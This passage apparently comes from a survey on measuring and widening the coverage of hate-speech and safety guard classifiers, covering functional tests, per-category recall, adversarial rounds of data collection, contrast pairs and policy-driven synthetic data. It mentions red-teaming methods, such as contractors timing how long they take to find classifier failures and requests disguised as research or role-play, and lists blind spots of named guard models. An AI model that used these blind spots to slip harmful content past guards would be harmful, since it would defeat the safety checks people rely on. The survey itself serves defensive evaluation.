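The two BERT classifiers had almost the same average F1 on random test splits of their own datasets, 70.8 and 70.3, but HateCheck showed that they had different weaknesses. On template sentences that differed only in the group they mentioned, the Davidson classifier was right 35% of the time for women and around 70% for every other group. The Founta classifier did worst on disabled people, at 37%. The two classifiers have the same architecture, so the difference probably comes from their training data.

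Good results on such a test are harder to interpret than bad ones. Röttger and colleagues warn that passing a test shows only that a classifier lacks one particular weakness. They also left out humour because people disagree about when a joke is hateful, so a perfect score would not measure how well a classifier handles jokes.

Recent models come close to a perfect score on HateCheck. Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026), in *To Jev or Not?*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol a definition of hate speech and measured an average F1 of 0.976. The same model scored 0.682 on a dataset of YouTube, Reddit and Twitter comments, using that dataset's own definition. Part of the gap may reflect labels that do not follow the definition closely. Even so, a near-perfect score on HateCheck did not guarantee good results on real comments.

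Later projects have extended the list of tests to other languages. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten, with 27 tests for most of them. *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) contains 13,579 checked cases in Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. Models tested on them had the most trouble with slang. Local experts chose the groups for each country, adding people living with HIV in the Philippines and Vietnam and vulnerable workers in Thailand, neither of which is among the original seven groups.

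Translated templates can themselves leave things out. Ng and colleagues found that theirs missed colloquial expressions, so they had a language model write another 19,802 cases in a more casual style. Native speakers checked only 400 of these.

### Recall by category

If a test set records the category of each harmful example, anyone can calculate recall separately for each category. *Poly-Guard* does something similar for eight areas of use, such as finance and social media, some of them subdivided. Its developers extracted more than 400 risk categories from over 150 policy documents, then had language models write examples that break each rule and similar ones that do not. The table gives the lowest and highest recall for four of the 19 guard models they tested.

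| Guard model | Lowest recall | Highest recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 3.4% (EU data protection law) | 75.9% (cybersecurity) |
| WildGuard | 50.3% (code generation) | 90.2% (EU data protection law) |
| Granite Guardian 3B | 54.6% (code generation) | 90.0% (cybersecurity) |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 43.9% (education) | 53.3% (cybersecurity) |

A model can have a narrow spread and still perform poorly. Llama Guard 3 1B had the most even results of the four, but about half of what it flagged was harmless, the same as if it had flagged at random on a balanced test.

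Newer versions of a model can also improve in one area and get worse in another. Between Llama Guard 2 and Llama Guard 4, recall on social media messages rose from 36% to 55%, while recall on violations of the EU's AI Act fell from 53% to 4%. A model's developers may never have intended it to enforce a particular rule, so low recall doesn't always indicate a gap in the training data.

GuardZoo has broader categories but draws on existing datasets instead of examples written for the benchmark. Mo and colleagues sorted 32,460 conversations into one safe and 15 unsafe categories. Three language models labelled every conversation, and people decided the 12,327 cases where the models disagreed. About 35% of the unsafe conversations belong to more than one category.

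The other unsafe conversations include 2,259 in the hate speech and harassment category but only 70 in the child abuse category. If a classifier caught 90% of each group, the margin of error for its measured recall would be about one percentage point for hate speech and seven for child abuse. A test set containing a fifth of the data would have only about 14 child abuse cases, which would increase that margin to about 16 points. Estimates of recall are therefore least precise for rare categories, where thin coverage is also most likely.

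Mo and colleagues report results for five groups of categories. After training on GuardZoo, Qwen3Guard-8B had an average F1 of 74 on social risks such as hate speech and misinformation and 83 on the safety of AI agents, with the other groups in between. This spread is much narrower than most of the spreads in *Poly-Guard*, as expected when training and test conversations come from the same datasets. Grouping can also hide differences between categories, since the "harm" group combines child abuse with weapons, drugs, self-harm and cruelty to animals.

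### Testing with a different set of categories

Developers often use one list of categories to collect both training data and test data, so both lack anything missing from the list. Suppose a training set divides violence by weapon into blades, guns and fists, and the classifier catches about 95% of each. A second team divides violence by who commits it and writes 50 new examples each for strangers, partners and carers. The classifier catches 47, 44 and 21 of them. The low figure for carers shows a gap in the training set, perhaps because carers often do harm by withholding food or medicine, which involves no weapon.

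*Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of test on a guard model with three billion parameters. The model receives a text and a yes-or-no question, such as whether the text promotes violence. The developers drew up a list of 73 narrow categories for training and a separate list of 52 for testing. No category on one list has an exact match on the other. For hate, the training list has 15 categories and the test list has four. The training list divides sexual content by how explicit it is, while the test list divides it by consent.

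The test also pairs texts from neighbouring categories. For example, when asked about physical violence, the model might have to answer "yes" for a text that describes an assault and "no" for one that describes a kidnapping. Both texts are harmful, so recognising harm in general is not enough to answer both correctly.

A version of the model trained only on public datasets scored an F1 of 88.5 on part of AEGIS2.0, one of the public benchmarks. On the separate categories, its F1 was 61.1, below the roughly 77 it would have scored by answering "yes" every time, and it caught 46% of the positive examples. Some of the drop occurs because telling similar harms apart is harder, so the two scores do not measure coverage alone.

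The same language models wrote the test examples for this comparison and some of the developers' training data. Adding that data raised recall from 46% to 95%, but part of the gain could come from a shared writing style. The developers used different language models to write the final test, on which the finished classifier scored 91.3.

A second list can have the same omissions as the first. The same developers designed the training list and the test list, and 10 of the 12 broad areas on the test list have a rough counterpart on the training list. A list written by people with a different background, such as nurses or social workers in the case of violence, would be more likely to include something the first list omits.

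### How long people take to find a failure

The tests described so far use examples prepared in advance. Redwood instead measured the average time contractors needed to find a failure in its injury classifier. For example, if contractors find 60 failures in 20 hours, the average is 20 minutes, and if they find 30 in a later version in the same time, it rises to 40 minutes.

A search that finds no failures also puts a lower limit on the average time between them. Suppose failures turn up at a constant average rate of one every m hours. The chance of finding none in T hours is then e^(−T/m), which is about 5% when T is three times m. The rule of three therefore works for hours as well as test cases, and a team that searches for 30 hours without finding a failure can say with 95% confidence that the average time between failures is at least 10 hours.

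That figure applies only to the people who searched and the methods they used. Kezins and colleagues say that such searches establish "the absence of attacks tried, not the absence of attacks possible". Redwood's contractors, for example, had missed the kind of failure that a researcher found in about an hour.

The average time also doesn't measure how many gaps there are. Thirty failures could all be versions of one trick, and fixing the gap that trick exploits might make the average much longer while leaving every other gap in place.

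### What each method depends on

| Method | What it needs | Gaps it can find |
|---|---|---|
| Counting patterns | Attributes recorded for every training example | Combinations of those attributes with few or no examples |
| Nearest training example | Training texts, test texts and a measure of similarity | Test texts unlike anything in the training set |
| Functional tests | A list of abilities, and cases with clear labels | Failures on a listed ability |
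| Recall by category | A test set with enough labelled examples of each category | Categories on which the classifier does badly |
| Separate categories | A second list of categories and new examples for it | Failures that the training categories hide |
| Time to failure | Skilled people, many hours and access to the classifier | Failures that nobody had listed beforehand |

Counting and measuring distance use the data itself, so they can reveal a gap before anyone trains a classifier. They can't show whether the gap matters, because a classifier may handle a missing subtype well, as the test with removed topics showed. The other four methods reveal mistakes, but besides a gap in the data, a mistake can come from a small model, an unclear definition or a badly chosen threshold. To connect a mistake to a gap, someone has to change the training data and see whether the mistake goes away.

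All six methods also depend on someone's choice of which differences matter. Someone chooses the attributes, abilities or categories, just as someone has to choose the subtypes for a Good–Turing estimate. When the method measures distance, whoever picks the embedding decides which texts count as similar. A timed search depends on what the searchers think of trying. Guard models miss harmful passages in long documents, for example, but researchers could not measure this until they began to vary length, because the benchmarks were made up of short texts.

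The methods can fill some of each other's gaps if used in the right order. An open-ended search or an interview can reveal a dimension that nobody had listed. For example, staff at anti-hate organisations told Röttger and colleagues that moderation systems were flagging people who quoted abuse to object to it. Researchers can then write tests for that dimension and count how many training examples include it.

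## Which ways of widening the training data have been shown to work?

Three ways of filling gaps in the training data have raised test scores. The first is to search for texts that the current classifier gets wrong, retrain on them and search again. The second is to have a language model write examples from a detailed list of harms. The third is to combine existing datasets or have a model label large amounts of text from the web. The first has the strongest evidence because one experiment compared it with collecting the same number of ordinary examples, although that experiment did not concern violence or abuse.

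### Searching for errors over many rounds

Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from the Worst*, first trained a hate speech classifier on 468,928 entries from 11 public datasets. They then collected new entries in four rounds and retrained the classifier between rounds. Annotators typed in texts, saw the classifier's answer at once, and tried to get it to pass hateful text or flag harmless text. Each round added about 10,000 entries, for a total of 41,255.

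In round 1, annotators followed their own ideas. In round 2, the researchers gave them 22 known weaknesses to exploit. In rounds 3 and 4, they adapted material from real hate sites, and in round 4 each annotator also concentrated on one target group. From round 2 on, annotators made half of the entries by changing an existing text just enough to reverse its label.

The share of entries that fooled the current classifier fell from 54.7% in round 1 to 34.3% in round 2 and 27.7% in round 4. Part of the first drop may not reflect a better classifier, because annotators in round 2 altered existing texts without live feedback. But annotators were also becoming more skilled, which would hide some of the classifier's improvement.

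On HateCheck, the set of functional tests described earlier, the starting classifier classified 60% of cases correctly, and the one used in round 4 classified 95% correctly. HateCheck tests many of the same weaknesses that the researchers had listed for round 2, so this gain probably overstates the general improvement. After round 1, the classifier caught 91% of the hateful cases but passed only 67% of the harmless ones, fewer than before. This may be because round 1 had produced almost twice as many hateful entries as harmless ones. The later rounds were balanced, and the round 4 classifier passed 93% of the harmless cases.

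The kind of example mattered more than the number. A classifier trained only on the roughly 8,000 examples from round 2 had an average F1 of 74.9 on the round 4 test texts. One trained on the 11 public datasets and round 1 scored 63.4, despite having almost 60 times as many examples. The comparison favours round 2 somewhat, because half of the texts in both round 2 and round 4 were altered versions of others.

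Even so, the examples that annotators wrote while searching for errors did not cover the kinds of hate evenly. The classifiers misclassified 55% of texts that supported hateful groups or actions, the highest rate for any kind, but annotators wrote only 207 of these texts in three rounds. The number of threats fell from 376 in round 2 to 82 in round 4.

Vidgen and colleagues did not put the same effort into collecting ordinary examples for comparison, so their results cannot show how much of the gain came from the search. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) made that comparison in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*. Their task was to decide whether a sentence follows from a paragraph. Three groups of crowd workers each wrote 550 sentences per round, for 20 rounds, about the same ten paragraphs. One group worked without a classifier, one tried to fool a classifier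 that never changed, and one tried to fool a classifier that the researchers retrained after every round.

The researchers tested the classifiers on about 980 sentences that experts had written without trying to fool any model. After 20 rounds, the classifier trained on the third group's sentences was 84.4% accurate, compared with 93.2% for humans. It made 26% fewer errors than the classifier trained on ordinary sentences, which implies that the latter was about 79% accurate. Over the first four rounds, however, the ordinary sentences produced the better classifier. Redwood's few rounds of hard cases may therefore have been too few to show what the method can do.

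The retrained classifier also seems to have made workers vary their approach. Wallace and colleagues compared each sentence with the most similar other sentence from the same group. The sentences written against the unchanging classifier were slightly more alike than the ordinary ones, while those written against the retrained classifier were the least alike. Ordinary sentences also contained more shortcuts. A classifier given only the sentence, without the paragraph it was supposed to follow from, guessed the label correctly for 75.4% of ordinary sentences, compared with 69.7% of those written against the retrained classifier.

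The method costs about twice as much per example, though Wallace and colleagues judge it better value in the long run because the benefit of ordinary sentences soon levelled off. Vidgen and colleagues needed 20 trained annotators working varying hours over four months at £16 an hour. A more serious limitation is that the gain did not extend beyond the ten paragraphs. On two outside test sets, all three classifiers did about as well as the model they started from.

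### Automating the search

Recent work replaces the annotators with language models. *Learning What to Fail On* (Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model writes new examples for sentence inference. The system keeps an example if the current classifier gets it wrong and three other models all give it the intended label. It then groups the examples by type of mistake, and a small program learns which groups are most useful for retraining.

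This raised a classifier's accuracy from 54.7% to 72.0% on a test covering many genres. The system chose its new examples from fewer than 13,000 candidates. Training on about 685,000 machine-written examples that did not target the classifier's mistakes gave an accuracy of only 57.6%. Part of the gain came from mixing in original training examples to keep the classifier from forgetting what it had learned. Without them, accuracy was 69.2%. One version without the three checking models reached 71.1%, so most of the gain did not depend on them.

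*AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared fixed and updated attack strategies over ten rounds of training a guard for AI agents. Updating the strategies reduced missed violations by 24% on familiar kinds of scenario, but the guard also blocked another 0.75% of legitimate tasks.

More rounds do not always bring steady gains. In *Summarize, Judge, Refine* (2026), a content moderation system's F1 on one group of violations fell from 74.8 to 72.3 and then rose to 79.3 over three rounds. In *RePair* (2026), a study of matching images with captions, one round of examples built from the model's errors raised accuracy by 0.38 points and the next by 0.09. The remaining errors were rarer and harder, so new examples of them helped less.

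### How a contrast pair works

The altered texts in *Learning from the Worst* form contrast pairs with their originals. For violence, a pair might be:

- "The nurse held his head under the water until he stopped struggling."
- "The nurse held his head under the water until the shampoo was gone."

In logistic regression, each passage changes the weights of its words in proportion to the correct label (1 or 0) minus the current score. Suppose the classifier has learned that heads held under water mean violence, so it scores both the drowning and the hair wash at 0.9. The drowning raises the weights of its words by 0.1, and the hair wash lowers those of its words by 0.9. The weights of the shared words therefore fall by 0.8 in total, while the weight of "struggling" rises and that of "shampoo" falls. If the sentences score p and q, the total change to the shared words' weights is 1 − p − q,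 so once the two scores add up to 1, only the weights of the words that differ keep changing.

A pair corrects only the shortcut its author had in mind. This one teaches the classifier not to rely on water and, because both sentences mention a nurse, would also discourage any association between nurses and violence. It wouldn't help the classifier recognise an injury that the text only implies. Vidgen and colleagues' annotators changed the target of an attack, negated it, reversed its sentiment or quoted it to comment on it. Using several kinds of change makes the classifier less likely to learn to recognise just one.

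### Writing examples from a list of harms

Developers can also widen the training data before they have a classifier to search for errors. They start with a written policy and have a language model produce examples of everything the policy forbids and permits. This method originated with Constitutional Classifiers, which Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic described in 2025. *HaloGuard 1.0*, released by Astroware AI in July 2026, uses it to screen requests to chatbots in 46 languages.

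HaloGuard's developers wrote 46 policies and divided them into 2,940 subcategories. Twenty-nine of the policies cover harms, and the other 17 cover harmless topics such as education and programming. The developers specified a harmless partner for each harmful subcategory. Arson, for example, is paired with fire investigation, which shares words such as "accelerant". A language model might write a request for help burning down a building and pair it with a question about how investigators detect traces of accelerant. The software will not assemble the training set if any partner is missing.

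The final collection has 1,259,451 records. About 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to harmful, and 17% are ordinary harmless requests. The developers kept all versions of an example, including its partner and translations, in the same data split. Otherwise a model could have been trained on the arson request and then tested on the fire investigation question.

These pairs are looser than the two sentences about the nurse, because everything except the topic and the alarming vocabulary can change. Each harmless partner takes one of nine angles, such as law, history or journalism, so a classifier could learn the shortcut that a scholarly tone means a request is safe. The developers tried to prevent this by adding disguises such as research pretexts and role-play to both harmful and harmless requests.

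HaloGuard's developers ran the comparison with other guard models themselves. Across seven benchmarks, the 0.8-billion-parameter version averaged an F1 of 90.9 and the 4-billion-parameter version 92.1, compared with 87.0 for the best competitor, PolyGuard-Qwen. The developers had used real prompts from the training sets of four of the benchmarks as style examples, which may have helped HaloGuard on those tests. On the other three, the smaller version averaged 94.1 and PolyGuard-Qwen 90.9, but one benchmark accounted for nearly all of the difference.

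The developers also re-examined 1,420 of HaloGuard's apparent mistakes and concluded that the benchmarks' labels were wrong for 77% of the missed harms. One benchmark had labeled a request for 20 paraphrases of "I hate you" as harmful. Correcting such labels raised the smaller version's F1 to 95.3. But the judges applied HaloGuard's own policy and looked only at its mistakes, so the corrected score isn't comparable with the other models' uncorrected scores.

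On the developers' multilingual test, the smaller version flagged 68.5% of harmless prompts in South Asian languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian ones, compared with 16% to 23% elsewhere. The developers attribute this partly to a low share of harmful examples in those languages, but their own figures don't support that explanation. Harmful examples make up 29% and 30% of the training data in those two groups, but only 25% in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, where the model made far fewer false alarms.

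### Does a finer list mean better coverage?

*HaloGuard 1.0* claims that "coverage completeness is bounded by taxonomy resolution", meaning that a training set can be only as complete as its list of subcategories is detailed. There are good reasons to use narrow subcategories. They draw more varied examples from the language model, as noted earlier, and they make it possible to choose harmless partners, since it is clear what the partner of arson should be but not that of violence in general.

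However, the claim is wrong as a strict limit, even for HaloGuard. Its developers added handmade examples to fix failures that they say the list "does not reach". The real prompts used as style models could also have introduced situations that no subcategory mentions.

A detailed list of subcategories can still be narrow. Splitting stabbings into a hundred subcategories would not add any examples of drowning. By design, HaloGuard's list excludes abuse that makes no request of the chatbot, so its classifier gives a plain insult a score near zero. Adding one policy on insults might change that, but adding more subcategories of harmful requests would not.

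HaloGuard differs from its competitors in its list, pairs, languages and base model, so one cannot tell from its benchmark scores how much the fine division contributed. To measure this, one could train three classifiers, generating the same number of examples for each from the 46 policies, the 490 intermediate categories or the 2,940 subcategories, and test them on harms that another team had listed.

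Errors can also reveal what is missing from the list. *SafeVision* (2025) describes an image classifier that combines the two approaches. After each round of training, its developers examine the images it got wrong. If some belong to no existing category, a language model adds to the written policy before the next round.

### Combining datasets and labelling web text

Collecting existing text avoids the artificial style of machine-written examples. In *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data*, Dang, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026) combined sixteen hate speech datasets in English, German, Spanish and Vietnamese, with about 126,000 training examples in total. They also collected millions of texts from web pages that looked like forums or discussions. The table gives average F1 scores for BERT.

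| Training data | English | German | Vietnamese | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All datasets in the test language only | 86.6 | 71.9 | – | 75.0 |
| Seven datasets, none in Spanish | 74.6 | 68.3 | 72.2 | 45.2 |
| The seven plus 46,000 machine-labelled web texts | 83.1 | 64.8 | 71.0 | 46.7 |
| All sixteen datasets | 86.6 | 74.4 | 72.3 | 76.9 |

Going from seven datasets to sixteen raised the Spanish score by almost 32 points, because the larger mixture included training examples from the Spanish datasets used in the test. Adding datasets in the other languages to a language's own datasets helped much less, raising scores by two or three points in German and Spanish and not at all in English. Combining datasets therefore works mainly when one of them resembles the text the classifier will process.

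The machine-labelled web texts raised the English score by 8.5 points but lowered the German score by 3.5, even though more than half of the texts were German. The labelling model, Qwen2.5-14B, had marked 65% of the English texts as hateful or offensive but only 13% of the German ones. Training on so much German text labelled harmless may have made the classifier label German text as hateful too rarely.

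Nearly all of the English gain came from one dataset, the Davidson tweets described earlier, where F1 rose from 49.4 to 78.4. On the other six English datasets, F1 changed by between −3.7 and +1.5 points. To combine the sixteen datasets, Dang and colleagues merged Davidson's separate labels for hate speech and merely offensive language, which raised the share of "hateful" tweets from about 6% to 83%. They also instructed the labelling model to count offensive text as hateful. BERT may therefore have learned this broader definition from the web texts more than it learned new kinds of hate.

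In a larger trial, four language models labelled 240,647 web texts. Gemma labelled 6% of them hateful, while Llama labelled only 0.2% hateful. A small program trained on human labels combined the four models' answers and marked 3,122 texts, or 1.3%, as hateful. Adding all these texts to the human-labelled data raised a one-billion-parameter model's F1 from 54.8 to 65.4, but raised Qwen2.5-14B's only from 76.1 to 76.7. Qwen2.5-14B's German score fell slightly. Qwen2.5-14B was one of the four labellers, so it had less to learn from the labels than the small model did.

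Dang and colleagues also used the web texts without labels, training BERT to predict hidden words in them before training it on labelled examples. This added 1.5 points with seven datasets and 0.6 with sixteen.

A random sample of web text contains so little hate that labelling it is an inefficient way to find examples. *Enhancing User Safety* (Kumar, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google searches for rare cases before labelling them. Its system has to block ads that are offensive next to a particular search, such as an ad for a "night out dress" beside a search for an eight-year-old's graduation dress. A program starts with ads that people have labelled offensive and looks for others with similar images or landing pages. People label several thousand of these cases, which help train a large Gemini model. That model then labels enough examples to train a small, fast classifier.

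In a live trial, the small classifier reduced offensive pairings shown by more than 80% without increasing false positives. This is the best evidence here of a benefit in actual use. However, the old classifier was simple and didn't use a large model's labels, so the trial doesn't show how much the search for similar ads contributed to the reduction. The search also starts from known offensive ads, so it could miss a kind of offence that resembles none of them.

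### Gaps that pass from the source to the classifier

Whoever writes or labels the examples can pass on their own omissions, as Vidgen and colleagues found with human annotators. After round 2, their classifier did well on test entries by the same ten annotators who had written the training entries, but it did substantially worse on entries by annotators whose work had been removed from the training data. Some annotators had also reused templates and changed only the name of the group, a practice the researchers then banned.

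Using language models to write or translate examples can also skew the training data. HaloGuard's developers found that machine-written prompts tended to be cleaner and longer than requested, so they used real prompts as style examples. The models that translated their examples also refused to translate some of the harmful ones, typically 5% to 20% depending on the language. These refusals are unlikely to be random, and if the models refuse the most disturbing requests most often, the translated data will underrepresent those requests.

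Automatic checks can remove good examples as well as bad ones. HaloGuard's developers used another model to check whether each translation of a harmful request was still harmful. In a trial with Amharic, the model rejected 29 of 30 translations that manual review and a separate check had found accurate, so the developers stopped using it for Amharic and some other African languages. Kazoom and colleagues' system discards an example if any of its three checking models disagrees with the intended label. This removes many wrong labels, but also correctly labelled examples that fool both the classifier and a checking model, and those may be the ones the training data lacks most.

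Google tried to avoid a similar problem in its trial by judging the results with a larger model that had a different design from the labelling model. Both were versions of Gemini, so they may still have shared some blind spots. When experts and the judging model disagreed on difficult cases, a panel sided with the model more often than with the experts. This is some evidence that the model was accurate on the cases people chose to check, but it cannot reveal a kind of offence that neither the models nor those people had thought of.
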